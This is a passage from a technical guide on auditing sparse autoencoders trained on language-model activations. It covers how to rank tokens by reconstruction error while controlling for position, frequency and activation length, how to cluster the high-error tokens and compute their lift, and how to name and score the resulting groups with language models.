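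where $k$ is the variance between occurrences of the same item divided by the variance between the items' true means. If the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.1, $k$ is 9. With an overall mean of 0.1, an item that averages 0.42 over five occurrences drops to 0.21, while one that averages 0.30 over 200 occurrences stays at 0.29 and moves ahead of it. Repeated occurrences in one document are not independent, so $n_v$ should count documents when an item clusters in a few of them. The simplest check is to build the list from half the documents and see whether the same items stand out in the other half.

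Ranking single occurrences avoids the problem at this stage, because the reconstruction error of one token in one text is an exact number that doesn't change when recomputed. It also suits failures that depend on context, as Gurnee's seemed to. But in the first few layers of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues predicted the size of the error better from the token's identity than from the activation. Averaging over vocabulary items therefore makes sense in early layers, provided each item has enough occurrences.

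### Position in the text

Tokens later in a text are harder to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues found this in texts of only 64 tokens, and they suggest the model has more features active once it has read more. On Gemma 2 9B, the Gemma Scope team found that the error on the residual stream started close to zero, rose steeply over the first few tokens and then gradually levelled off. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, the error was nearly flat after about 100 tokens. For SAEs trained on the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons, the other main component of each layer, it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. The loss increase was too noisy to show a clear trend, though it seemed a little lower for the first few tokens.

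Gao and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the activation at the first token position is more than ten times as long as those at other positions, except in the early layers and the last layer. SAEs reconstruct it very well relative to its length, but replacing it with the reconstruction increases the loss more than doing so at other positions. Suppose an ordinary activation has length 1 and the SAE misses 20% of its squared length, while the first activation has length 10 and the SAE misses only 1%. The squared errors are 0.2 and 1, so the first activation has the larger error vector despite its much lower relative error.

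Gao and colleagues connect the extra damage to earlier findings that attention heads attend to the first token when no other token is useful to them. A change at that position could therefore disturb predictions throughout the text. Since errors there are little help in finding which concepts the dictionary lacks, the first position should be ranked separately or left out.

Discarding the first 200 positions, as Engels and colleagues did, removes most of the position effect. It also removes about a fifth of a 1,024-token context, including most titles, headers and opening sentences, which may contain failures of their own. It would remove all of the 128-token texts that Gurnee used. Comparing each token with others at similar positions allows for the position effect without discarding any text.

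### Rare tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) found in *Tokenized SAEs* that SAEs reconstruct common tokens better than rare ones. They ran GPT-2 small on single tokens from across its vocabulary, each preceded by a start marker, and measured the squared reconstruction error of a public set of SAEs. At layers 5, 8 and 11, the error was lower for tokens that appeared more often in a large web corpus. The trend was weaker for pairs of tokens, perhaps because common pairs consist of common tokens.

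Dooms and Wilhelm attribute this to an imbalance in the training data. Some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as others, so an SAE reduces its average error most by storing the common ones. They estimate that between 35% and 45% of the latents in these SAEs mainly reconstruct common single tokens. As a remedy, they gave the decoder a separate learned vector for every vocabulary item, and the modified SAEs reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active latents. This result supports the idea that ordinary SAEs use much of their capacity for token identity, but it doesn't show that rarity causes large errors in normal text.

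Gurnee, however, found no correlation between a token's frequency and its KL gap, apparently using the same public SAEs. The two findings are compatible because they concern different texts and different measures. Dooms and Wilhelm tested tokens with no context, where the activation contains little besides the token's identity. Gurnee tested tokens in running text, where the activation also carries information from earlier words, so a poorly stored token identity may account for less of the error.

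The choice of error measure matters even more. The forum post *Tokenized SAEs*, which describes the same work, reports that a model's activation in a long text closely resembles its activation for the last few tokens alone. The two are close enough in squared error for one to approximate the other, but not close enough to preserve the model's predictions. Token identity therefore accounts for much of an activation's geometry and less of what the model predicts from it. If the SAE blurs which rare token it was, the squared error could be large even though the next prediction changes little.

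Noise may have weakened Gurnee's correlation too. With the standard deviations from the earlier example (0.1 between items and 0.3 between occurrences), the noise left after averaging over five occurrences would shrink a true correlation of −0.30 to about −0.18. That could hide a weak effect but not a strong one. No one appears to have published the direct test, which is to plot squared error and KL divergence against frequency for the same tokens in running text. Until someone does, it is sensible to allow for frequency when ranking by reconstruction error, and to check whether frequency matters before allowing for it in a KL ranking.

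### How far simple causes explain the error

Looking for categories of high-error tokens would have little point if activation length and token identity explained nearly all the variation in error. Engels and colleagues tested this on SAEs with 131,000 latents and an L0 near 60, at many layers of Gemma 2 9B. They used linear regression to predict the size of each token's error vector, first from the whole activation and then from four simpler variables: the token's identity, the length of its activation, the number of active latents and the model's own loss on the prediction. Except in the first few layers, the whole activation predicted error size much better than any of the four, especially at later layers.

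In their main experiments, which also covered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a linear probe, a single direction $a$ whose dot product with the activation predicts the squared error:

$$a \cdot x \approx \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

They fitted the probe on 150,000 activations and tested it on the other 97,000. They report that it explained 70% to 95% of the variance, but that range can't cover every layer, since they also report that the share was low in the first few layers and dropped steeply in the last few. At least in the middle layers, something about the content of the activation predicts how badly the SAE will do, and the simple variables don't capture most of it. They tested each simple variable only on its own, so a combination might do better.

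### Whether another SAE gives the same list

A token could also rank high because of an accident in one SAE's training. Comparing two SAEs of different sizes helps to rule this out. When Engels and colleagues predicted larger SAEs' errors from those of smaller ones, the fit was good overall, though it got worse as the difference in size grew. They suggest that once an SAE has about 16,000 latents, much of its error comes from sources that additional latents hardly reduce. If so, the larger SAE's error on a token is mostly the smaller SAE's error, slightly reduced.

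A good fit over all tokens doesn't guarantee the same list, though. If one SAE's error explains 90% of the variance in another's, and the two are jointly normal, only about two thirds of the tokens in one SAE's top 1% will also be in the other's. Real scores are not normal, so the overlap could be higher or lower, and a researcher should count it directly.

Keeping only the tokens that both SAEs reconstruct badly gives a more stable list, but it leaves out tokens that only the SAE being studied reconstructs badly. If the larger SAE has a latent for chemical formulas and the smaller one doesn't, the formulas disappear from the shared list, although they are a clear example of a gap in the smaller SAE. A better approach is to rank tokens for the SAE being studied and record each token's score under the other SAE beside it.

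### Comparing each token with similar ones

A researcher can allow for position, activation length and token frequency by sorting the tokens into cells and comparing each token's error with the errors of others in its cell. With two million tokens, four bands of position, ten of length and ten of frequency give 400 cells with an average of 5,000 tokens. Frequencies should come from the SAE's training data or the closest available substitute, because a small test corpus can't measure how often rare tokens occur. Length and frequency may be related, which would leave some cells nearly empty, so the researcher should merge any cell that has fewer than about 200 tokens with a neighbour.

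The matched score of token $i$, with raw score $s_i$ in cell $c$, is then

$$m_i = \frac{s_i - \text{median}_c}{\text{IQR}_c}$$

where $\text{IQR}_c$ is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles in the cell. The median and these percentiles are better than the mean and standard deviation here, since a few enormous errors hardly move them.

| Token | Squared error | Cell median | Cell IQR | Matched score |
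|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long activation, late position | 40 | 35 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary length, early position | 12 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |

The raw ranking puts the late token far ahead, although its error is normal for a token of its kind. The matched ranking reverses the order. The same formula works for loss increases, which can be negative. The formula becomes unstable when a cell's IQR is close to zero, so the denominator needs a minimum value.

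Matching can also hide a real failure. If chemical symbols make up most of the cell for long activations of rare tokens, they raise the median their errors are compared with, so none of them looks unusual. Looking at the ten most common items in each cell will reveal this.

An SAE may reconstruct chemical names badly because few of them appeared in its training data, in which case matching on frequency removes them from the list. Matching is appropriate for a researcher asking whether chemistry is unusually hard for the SAE, because the fair comparison is with other rare words, but a researcher who plans to use the SAE to study chemistry needs to know about the errors whatever their cause. It is best to keep both the raw and the matched list. A group with high lift in the raw list and a lift near 1 in the matched list has high error because of position, length or frequency, and the researcher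 can find out which by matching on one variable at a time.

The number of active latents should not be used as a matching variable. It depends on the SAE itself, and a token may have few active latents because the dictionary has nothing suitable for it. Matching on this number would compare that token with others that also have few active latents, making the failure look normal.

The worst choice would be to match on the whole activation, for instance by subtracting the linear probe's prediction and ranking what remains. This looks attractive because the probe predicts the error so well, but it would remove the very categories that the researcher wants to find. Suppose the activation is a sum of features with directions $y_j$ at right angles to one another, each of length 1. Feature $j$ has strength $w_j$, which is either zero or a fixed value $s_j$. If the SAE reconstructs every feature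 perfectly except for a missing set $M$, the squared error is the sum of $w_j^2$ over $M$. A probe that adds up the missing directions, each weighted by its usual strength, predicts this exactly:

$$a = \sum_{j \in M} s_j\,y_j \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \cdot x = \sum_{j \in M} s_j\,w_j = \sum_{j \in M} w_j^2 = \|e\|^2$$

If the dictionary has no latent for chemical formulas, the probe contains the chemical-formula direction, and subtracting its prediction reduces the formulas' scores to zero. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the subtraction would be less complete. But Engels and colleagues explain their probes' success in essentially this way. They checked the explanation on SAE reconstructions, where they knew the component directions, and the probe's weights roughly matched the directions' average strengths. Subtracting each vocabulary item's average error is a milder version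 of the same mistake, because it removes any failure that affects one item in every context.

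## Grouping the high-error tokens

Nobody can reliably spot what 10,000 high-error tokens have in common by reading through a list, so a researcher first sorts them into clusters. In an invented audit of 1,000,000 tokens, the researcher keeps the 1% with the highest error. Of these 10,000 tokens, 400 are chess notation, such as "Nf3" or "Qxd5", and 2,500 are function words in ordinary prose, such as "of" and "which". Whether the chess tokens end up in one cluster depends on the vector that represents each token as well as on the clustering algorithm.

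### Which vector represents a token

The simplest choice is to cluster the tokens by their activations. This groups together tokens that the model represents similarly, so the clusters have shared content, such as chess moves or names of months. But the similarity also depends on features unrelated to the error. Commas may form a cluster because their activations are similar, even if the SAE fails on them for different reasons.

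A component common to all activations makes unrelated tokens look similar. If every activation has the same component of length 30 plus an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it, two tokens with unrelated individual parts still have a cosine similarity of 900/901, or about 0.999. Subtracting the mean activation removes the common component. In a model like Qwen-2.5-7B, where PC1 holds nearly all the variance, the researcher should also remove PC1, because otherwise it will dominate the distances.

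The error vector leaves out everything the SAE got right. If the dictionary has no chess direction, the chess tokens' error vectors all contain that direction, along with whatever else went wrong on each token. Suppose the chess part has length 1 and the rest has length 2 and differs from token to token. The error vectors of two chess tokens then have an average cosine similarity of 0.2. In 2,304 dimensions, the similarity of two unrelated random vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so 0.2 is far above chance. If the errors mostly lie within 50 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.14, and about 8% of unrelated pairs reach 0.2 by chance.

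Error vectors can also be similar when nothing is missing from the dictionary. A ReLU SAE makes its active coefficients too small, so tokens that share one very strong feature have error vectors along that feature's direction and will cluster together.

A text embedding does not use the SAE. It is a vector computed by a separate model that is designed to give similar vectors to passages with similar meanings. Clustering these vectors tends to group passages by topic. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) clustered 1,000 written solutions to school mathematics problems. An ordinary embedding grouped them by what the problem was about: time and speed, money, or counting objects. An embedding model that accepts instructions still grouped them by content, even when told to represent the style of reasoning.

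Grouping by topic is often too broad for single tokens, since it would put every comma in a chess article in the same group as the chess moves. A passage embedding may also cover text after the token, which the language model had not processed when it computed the activation. The researcher can avoid this by embedding only the text up to and including the token.

Jiang and colleagues did get groups by style when they represented each solution by its active latents. They used an SAE trained on Llama 3.3 70B, kept the 500 latents whose descriptions best matched "step by step reasoning", and recorded only whether each latent was active. One group contained solutions organized around "first" and "then". *Towards Interpretable and Inference-Optimal COT Reasoning with Sparse Autoencoder-Guided Generation* (2025) applies a similar idea to about four million individual tokens, representing each token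 by its most active latents and how strongly each one activated.

For an audit, though, the latents of the SAE under study are a poor choice for grouping tokens. An SAE without a chess latent represents "Nf3" with the nearest latents it has, perhaps those for codes made of letters and digits, so the chess tokens scatter among product numbers and map references. Latents from a different SAE help only if that SAE doesn't have the same gap.

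Active latents are not unique either. Delisle and Tan prove this for activations that all lie along one direction $v$. An SAE can reconstruct them with two latents whose directions are

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u$$

where $u$ is at right angles to $v$. Equal amounts of the two cancel along $u$ and leave only $v$. A second SAE can do the same with another direction $u'$ in place of $u$. The cosine similarity between a latent direction from one SAE and a latent direction from the other is then $\cos^2\theta$, which is about 0.01 when $\theta$ is 84°. Both SAEs reconstruct perfectly, yet their active latents have almost nothing in common. In practice, latents may also track the wrong property. In Naihin and Stambler's standard SAE, most of the latents active on tokens with long activations respond to length instead of content, so clustering by latents could simply return "long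 activations".

### Clustering by loss gradients

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, tried to group tokens by the skill a model uses to predict them. They were not studying SAEs, but their method is an early example of clustering single tokens by how a model processes them. For each token they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. If two predictions rely on the same part of the model, their gradients should be large in the same weights. They scaled each gradient to length 1, giving $\hat{h}_i$ for token $i$, and used the angle between gradients as the measure of similarity:

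$$s_{ij} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\big(\hat{h}_i \cdot \hat{h}_j\big)$$

Spectral clustering, which cuts a network of pairwise similarities into tightly connected parts, then produced the groups.

The model was the smallest in the Pythia family, with 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. Michaud and colleagues chose 10,000 tokens that it predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats. They reasoned that tokens can be grouped by mechanism only if the model has a working mechanism for predicting them. They left out tokens that the model could predict by copying an earlier phrase, because these were very common and were hard to cluster in early experiments.

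Many of the 400 clusters were coherent. One contained predictions that continue a numbered sequence. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for a consistent reason. This is probably in part because reducing the loss always means raising the score of the correct token, so two predictions of "time" have similar gradients at the output whatever led to them. In an SAE audit, the same effect could group the predictions that the SAE made worse by the word that came next instead of by the information the SAE lost.

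Storing 10,000 gradients of 19 million numbers each takes about 760 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and storing as many for a model with two billion parameters would take 80 terabytes. The gradient with respect to the activation is much smaller, with 2,304 numbers per token in Gemma-2-2B, but it covers only how later layers use the activation.

The method also assumes that each prediction depends on one skill, which Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic". They found that the loss on most tokens falls at several model sizes, as expected if several skills contribute. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) found a related problem after clustering contexts with variants of the method on Pythia-70M. One cluster seemed to represent a single skill, continuing a sequence, but tracing the parts of the model involved revealed a general mechanism for successors and several narrow mechanisms,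 which recognize patterns such as "A3 … A" and help predict "4".

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, dropped the one-skill assumption. They split each token's change in loss during training into contributions from separate directions in the model's weights, then clustered the tokens once per direction, so a token could belong to several groups. On three-digit addition, clustering the ordinary loss curves recovered only the position of the digit, while clustering the separate contributions also recovered the skill of carrying. The method needs saved copies of the model from throughout training, so it can't be applied directly to a comparison between an intact model and a spliced one. The addition result does suggest that a token's total loss increase can have several overlapping causes that the total doesn't show.

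### Three ways to form the groups

In k-means, the researcher chooses a number of clusters, and the algorithm starts with that many centres. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. On raw vectors, differences in length can decide the result. Dividing each vector by its own length prevents this, because the squared distance between two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1 depends only on the angle between them:

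$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$$

K-means is fast, and its final centres make it easy to assign tokens from the rest of the corpus to clusters. However, it places every token in a cluster, including garbled strings that resemble nothing else. It also tends to split a large, loose group such as function words before it separates a small one such as chess notation, because doing so often reduces the total squared distance more.

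HDBSCAN is a density-based algorithm that can leave tokens unassigned. It first measures how crowded each token's surroundings are, using the distance $c_m(a)$ from token $a$ to its $m$-th nearest neighbour. It then replaces the ordinary distance $d(a,b)$ between two tokens with

$$\max\{c_m(a),\ c_m(b),\ d(a,b)\}$$

so that a token in a sparse region counts as far from everything. The algorithm links the tokens by their shortest connections, cuts the longest links first, and keeps the groups that last over the widest range of cuts. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose it because it identifies outliers and finds clusters of different densities. Both properties suit an error list, which is likely to contain many one-off failures.

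Distances between vectors in thousands of dimensions are often too similar for density to separate clusters well, so researchers usually compress the vectors first. In *GRACE*, a benchmark of reasoning errors, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) did this with about 30,000 errors. After a language model had described each error in words, they embedded the descriptions and compressed the embeddings with UMAP, which tries to keep close neighbours close in fewer dimensions. HDBSCAN then formed 138 clusters and left 14% of the errors unassigned. Pham and colleagues merged the clusters by hand into eight categories.

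UMAP can split a continuous spread of points into separate groups, so it helps to check that the same clusters appear with several random seeds. It also helps to inspect the unassigned tokens. If HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size is set to 50, a real group of 40 tokens will be left unassigned or absorbed into a larger cluster.

K-means and HDBSCAN put each token in at most one cluster, but a chess move in a Finnish newspaper belongs with other chess moves and with other Finnish text. A second sparse dictionary allows both groupings. The researcher trains a small SAE on the vectors that represent the tokens, and the tokens that activate each latent form a group. Training the SAE on error vectors instead is more useful for diagnosing a category that already has a name. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) groups sentences from models' reasoning this way, using a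 deliberately small TopK SAE. The size of the dictionary sets the number of groups, and $k$ sets how many groups one sentence can belong to. With 10,000 high-error tokens, 100 latents and $k$ = 3, a group would have 300 tokens on average.

The second dictionary has the usual weaknesses of an SAE. Several latents may have nearly the same direction, which makes one group look like many, and training with a different random seed may produce different latents. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) measures both problems, along with the number of latents that almost never activate. A researcher should merge duplicate latents before counting groups or comparing their sizes.

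### How many groups, and whether they are stable

There is no correct number of clusters to find in advance. Michaud and colleagues tried many values because they had no principled way to choose one. Their 400 clusters for 10,000 tokens averaged 25 tokens each. At that size, the 400 chess tokens in the invented audit would fill 16 clusters. With ten clusters, the chess tokens would probably be mixed into a large group of symbols and numbers. Using too many clusters is safer than using too few, because a reader can see that 16 clusters all contain chess moves but may not notice them in a mixed cluster. Running the algorithm with 50, 100 and 200 clusters will show which groups persist.

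Resampling tests whether a cluster depends on a few texts. The researcher draws documents at random with replacement until there are as many as before, clusters their high-error tokens again, and looks for the new cluster $B$ that best matches each original cluster $A$. Counting only tokens that appear in both samples, the match is

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If $A$ has 400 tokens and $B$ contains 350 of them plus 50 others, $J$ is 350/450, or 0.78. As a rule of thumb, an average above about 0.75 over 50 or more resamples suggests a stable cluster, and an average below 0.5 suggests that the original cluster arose by chance. Each resample should draw whole documents, because tokens from the same document tend to be similar and drawing them separately would make the clusters look too stable.

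A stable cluster isn't necessarily a blind spot, since function words will probably form a very stable cluster on any list. Cluster size is a poor guide too. Michaud and colleagues tested their method on an artificial task with 500 known subtasks, where the number of examples per subtask was proportional to its rank raised to the power −1.4. For the cluster sizes, the exponent was about −1.1. Between the 10th and the 100th group, the true sizes therefore shrank by a factor of 25, but the cluster sizes by only 13.

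### BehaviorBox

The published method most similar to this whole procedure is *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025), which compares two language models instead of testing an SAE. It looks for kinds of words that one model predicts better than the other, without a predefined list of kinds. It uses a sparse dictionary, so a word in context can belong to several groups, whereas earlier methods for finding groups of errors mostly assigned each example to one cluster.

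The text was about 80 million words from Dolma, an open dataset of web pages, code, academic papers, books and encyclopedia articles. For each word, Tjuatja and Neubig took a 768-number embedding from Longformer, a separate model that reads the text on both sides of the word. They then appended the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ that the two language models gave to the word:

$$x_w = (e_w,\ p_1,\ p_2)$$

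Training an SAE on these 770 numbers would do little to make it reconstruct the last two, because they add so little to the squared error. Tjuatja and Neubig therefore scaled those two up until they made up 70% of the vector's total magnitude. In a trial on eight million words, 4.5% of the latents never activated at 70%, compared with 60.5% at 90%. Very high percentages also produced groups of words that had similar probability gaps but nothing else in common.

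The SAE had 3,000 latents, of which 50 were active per word on average. For each latent, Tjuatja and Neubig grouped up to 50 of the words that activated it most. They kept the group if the median gap between the two models' probabilities was more than 0.1, or if the median gap in log probability was more than 1. They had first tried a t-test on the mean gap, but it accepted groups in which the supposedly better model often did worse. A language model then proposed and checked a description of each group, and the researchers corrected or discarded the bad descriptions.

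They compared Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the 7-billion models with versions trained further for chat. The larger models did better on dialect and unusual spellings. The chat version of Llama-7B had a much worse perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) than the base version, 13.9 against 9.9. Yet it did better on 17 of the 26 groups that distinguished the two, including exclamation marks after emotional statements and "were" in phrases like "if you were". These results are compatible because the number of groups doesn't reflect how much text they cover. Llama-7B and OLMo-7B had almost the same perplexity but differed on 45 groups, more than in any comparison within a family.

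But the 45 groups overlap heavily. Of the 29 on which Llama did better, about half concern tabs in slightly different settings, and three have exactly the same description. Some groups also lost their gap once Tjuatja and Neubig removed the words that didn't fit the description. In the group described as landscapes and people's interactions with them, the median gap between the two Llama sizes was only 0.003 after this removal, so words outside the description must have supplied most of the difference that put the group on the list.

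To check the groups, Tjuatja and Neubig sampled 500 freely written texts each from Llama-13B and OLMo-13B. They picked eight strings, such as tabs and "https", that the groups suggested one model would write more often than the other. Six of the eight differences were in the expected direction and statistically significant at the 5% level. Only three (tabs, "https" and commas) would remain significant after a standard correction for running eight tests. The test supports some of the groups, but it measures how often the models write a string, not how well they predict it in existing text.

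Retraining the SAE from a different random initialization changed the groups considerably. Repetitive groups and groups with large probability gaps overlapped most between runs. Tjuatja and Neubig suggest that each run may produce a different set of correct groups, and that researchers could combine several runs. For an audit, it would be safer to report how many runs produced each group, since a group that arises by chance is unlikely to appear in most of them.

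### Using the intact and spliced models as the pair

BehaviorBox could compare a language model with the same model with an SAE spliced in, though no published study appears to have used it this way. The groups that passed the filter would be the kinds of text on which splicing changes the predictions most. The researcher could skip the original method's step of combining tokens into words, because both versions split text into the same tokens.

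BehaviorBox would need some changes to audit an SAE. It should use log probabilities, because raw probabilities hide damage to rare words. It should also pair each word's log probability with the activation one position earlier, where the model predicts the word, instead of with the word's own embedding.

Even then, the method would group tokens by the loss measured at each one, so in the treaty example it would pick out "of" instead of the year. To group the tokens that cause the loss, the researcher could replace the two probabilities with the caused score or the size of the error vector. The SAE used for grouping should be trained on vectors that don't come from the SAE under study, because otherwise a gap in the studied SAE's dictionary could also hide the group.

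### Lift in the invented audit

A cluster drawn from the high-error list doesn't reveal how many similar tokens the SAE handled well. Lift requires that number. For a group with $n_g$ of the corpus's $N$ tokens and $h_g$ of its $H$ high-error tokens, lift equals the group's rate of high-error tokens divided by the rate in the whole corpus:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{h_g / n_g}{H / N}$$

To count $n_g$, the researcher has to apply the cluster's definition to every token. With k-means, each token goes to the nearest centre if it is close enough. With a second dictionary, the encoder determines which groups a token belongs to. HDBSCAN has no built-in rule for this, so the researcher may need to train a simple classifier on its clusters. For all three methods, the count should come from documents not used in the clustering. A boundary drawn tightly around the known high-error tokens can exclude similar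 tokens that the SAE handled well, which makes the lift too high.

In the audit, 10,000 of 1,000,000 tokens are high-error, so the overall rate is 1%.

| Group | Tokens in corpus | High-error tokens | Rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess notation | 2,000 | 400 | 20% | 20 |
| Function words in ordinary prose | 300,000 | 2,500 | 0.83% | 0.83 |

At the overall rate, 20 chess tokens and 3,000 function words would have high error. Function words make up a quarter of the list only because they are 30% of the corpus, and the SAE does slightly better on them than on the average token, so their cluster is not a blind spot. The chess cluster is the one to investigate, even though it has less than a sixth as many tokens on the list.

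The lift of 20 still needs to be checked against comparable tokens. If tokens with similar positions, frequencies and activation lengths are high-error 4% of the time, chess notation is only five times as likely to be high-error as they are.

Small groups can reach a high lift by chance. If high-error tokens fell at random, a group of 50 tokens would contain 0.5 of them on average, and three would be enough for a lift of 6. About 1.4% of such groups would contain three or more, so an audit with 200 groups of this size would produce about three false alarms.

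A low lift can also hide a failure inside a large group. Suppose that 5,000 of the 300,000 function words occur in citations of statutes, and that these include 500 of the 2,500 high-error function words. The function words in citations then have a high-error rate of 10%, a lift of 10, while the remaining 295,000 have a lift of 0.68. Clustering the largest groups again on their own is therefore worthwhile before setting them aside.

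## Naming the groups and testing the names on new text

A clustering algorithm returns the chess tokens as a numbered list, and someone has to work out what they have in common. Once the cluster has a name, a researcher can look for the same kind of token in new text and check whether the SAE fails there too. A language model can write the names, but they depend heavily on which examples it receives.

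### Marked tokens and contrast examples

The researcher gives the language model perhaps 20 passages from the cluster, with the high-error token marked in each. Each passage should end at the marked token, because later tokens can't affect its activation. If the tokens were ranked by loss, the passage should also include the next token, because the loss depends on it.

If the model sees only these passages, it will probably name the topic. All 20 come from writing about chess, so "text about chess" is accurate, but it also describes "tournament" and "opponent" in the same articles, which the SAE may reconstruct well. Adding low-error tokens from those articles as contrast examples rules the name out, because it fits both sets. The model then has to find something that separates the moves from the surrounding prose.

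The choice of contrast examples determines how specific the name is. For the invented audit, the results might look like this:

| Contrast examples | Likely name |
|---|---|
| Low-error tokens from random web pages | Text about chess |
| Low-error tokens from the same chess articles | Chess moves in notation |
| Chess moves with low error | Chess moves in bracketed side variations |

The contrast in the last row is worth trying because the SAE handled 1,600 of the audit's 2,000 chess tokens well. But a name that specific can fit 20 examples by chance, so it needs testing more than the others.

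Jiang and colleagues used a similar prompt to label the latents of an SAE. They gave a language model ten texts in which the latent was active, with the active tokens marked, and ten in which it was inactive. They asked for the most specific and concise property present in the first set and absent from the second, preferably a single property rather than a list. They also told the model to look at the words before each marked token, which often explain why the latent is active.

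Their inactive texts had no marks, which makes sense for a latent that is inactive throughout the text. An audit compares single tokens, so the researcher should mark one low-error token in each contrast passage in the same way. Otherwise the model may compare whole passages and go back to naming topics. Allowing the answer "unclear" also helps, as Jiang and colleagues did when they labelled clusters, because some clusters have no common property.

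A group's name must describe something a reader can recognize without knowing the reconstruction error. "Unusual symbols that the SAE reconstructs badly" doesn't work, because a reader would need to look up the error scores to apply it to new text.

The 20 passages should be a random sample of the cluster, not its worst cases. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) compared the two approaches for latents. Explanations written from the strongest activations were concise and specific but missed many of the weaker activations. Explanations written from the whole range of activations covered more cases but were sometimes too broad.

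Some groups may have nothing in common except what the model is about to predict. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words associated with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. If a cluster seems to make no sense, the researcher can add the model's most likely next tokens to the prompt. Doing this for every cluster is probably unnecessary, because EleutherAI, the group behind the Paulo paper, reported in a July 2024 blog post that such extra information did not significantly improve explanations overall and often made them vaguer.

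### Detection scoring

Paulo and colleagues built their pipeline to explain latents, but its scoring method is a good starting point for an audit. They gave 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked, to Llama 3.1 70B and asked it for a short explanation of the latent. They then gave the explanation and five other passages to a language model and asked which passages activate the latent, a scoring method they call detection. For a latent explained as "words related to American football positions", the scorer should accept a sentence about a Patriots tight end and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

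When they compared ways to write explanations, they scored each latent on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. They took ten activating passages from each tenth of the latent's activation range, so an explanation that fitted only the strongest cases lost points.

A related test, called fuzzing, marks some tokens in each passage, and the task is to decide whether the marks are in the right place. An explanation that identifies the right tokens but ignores their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Human raters judged 81 explanations in a total of 700 contexts, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Comparing text embeddings of the explanation and the passage takes less compute, but the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with the human ratings.

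EleutherAI's post gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad for this latent, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Random counterexamples rarely show that the first is too broad, because few random passages contain "stop". An overly broad explanation such as "text about chess" would likewise score almost perfectly against random web pages. EleutherAI therefore also tried counterexamples from latents with similar dictionary directions, although the post describes this method as unfinished.

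### Names for clusters of texts and of model mistakes

Three published studies give some idea of how well a language model can name whole clusters, though none deals with SAE errors. Jiang and colleagues grouped texts, and the other two studies grouped language models' mistakes.

To name the clusters, Jiang and colleagues gave a language model five typical texts and the five most distinctive latents from each cluster. They put all the clusters in one prompt and required a different name for each. They then gave a model only the names, asked it to assign every text to one of them, and measured the share of each cluster's texts that it assigned to that cluster's name. The table gives these shares for the clusters of school mathematics solutions described earlier.

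| Representation used for clustering | Share returned, by cluster |
|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding | 42%, 94%, 98% |
| Embedding told to represent reasoning style | 52%, 98%, 88% |
| SAE latents related to reasoning | 75%, 55%, 73% |

Most topic names for the embedding clusters are easy to apply, while the explanation styles that name the SAE clusters are harder to tell apart. A high share therefore doesn't mean the name captures the property the researcher cares about.

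With 50 clusters, where random guessing would return about 2% of texts to their original cluster, the shares varied much more, from 0% to 100% in a sample of ten SAE clusters from The Pile. The model returned every description of an animal species to its cluster, but none of the texts from the cluster named "Abbreviated or Incomplete User Input". That name may still be accurate, because the sample also included a cluster named "Extremely Brief and Ambiguous User Inputs", and the model could have put the texts there. The measure also doesn't penalize a name so broad that the model assigns it texts from other clusters. Because the model sorted the same texts that the researchers had clustered, the test doesn't measure how well the names would work on new ones.

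In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) classified 7,049 wrong answers from 83 language models on 35 datasets. A language model wrote a short label for the first major mistake in each wrong answer. Where possible, it was also given other models' correct answers to the same question for contrast. A language model then merged the labels over several rounds into 17 categories, such as "Computation Error" and "Missing Required Element".

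When a model sorted the answers into these categories, it put one answer under "other" and 48 under "hard to analyze". Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also counted answers in rare and uninformative categories as uncovered, which brought the total to 295. They report that the taxonomy covers 95.2% of the errors, although 295 uncovered answers out of 7,049 would mean 95.8% coverage.

To check the assignments, they gave a judge model each sampled error with its assigned category and another chosen at random. The judge preferred the assigned category 92% of the time, but this test is fairly easy because the random alternative is often obviously wrong. An 8% rejection rate means that, on average, the judge would prefer about 1.3 of the 16 alternatives (0.08 × 16) to the assigned category, so many errors could fit another category better.

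For GRACE, the benchmark of reasoning errors, Pham and colleagues had a language model name each cluster from typical error descriptions and common tags. About 4,200 errors belonged to no cluster, so they got no name. Three judge models then applied the final eight categories to a much larger set of reasoning steps. All three agreed on whether a step was faulty for 79.2% of steps, and on the category for 62.1%. Human annotators had fairly good agreement on the category in deliberately difficult cases, with a chance-corrected score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

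The error categories in GRACE also closely matched the source of the text. At least 98% of the errors on two sets of exam questions were reasoning errors, while at least 97% of the errors on two sets of encyclopedia questions involved mishandled evidence. If a similar split appeared in an SAE audit, the researcher would need to check whether the group names describe anything more than the sources.

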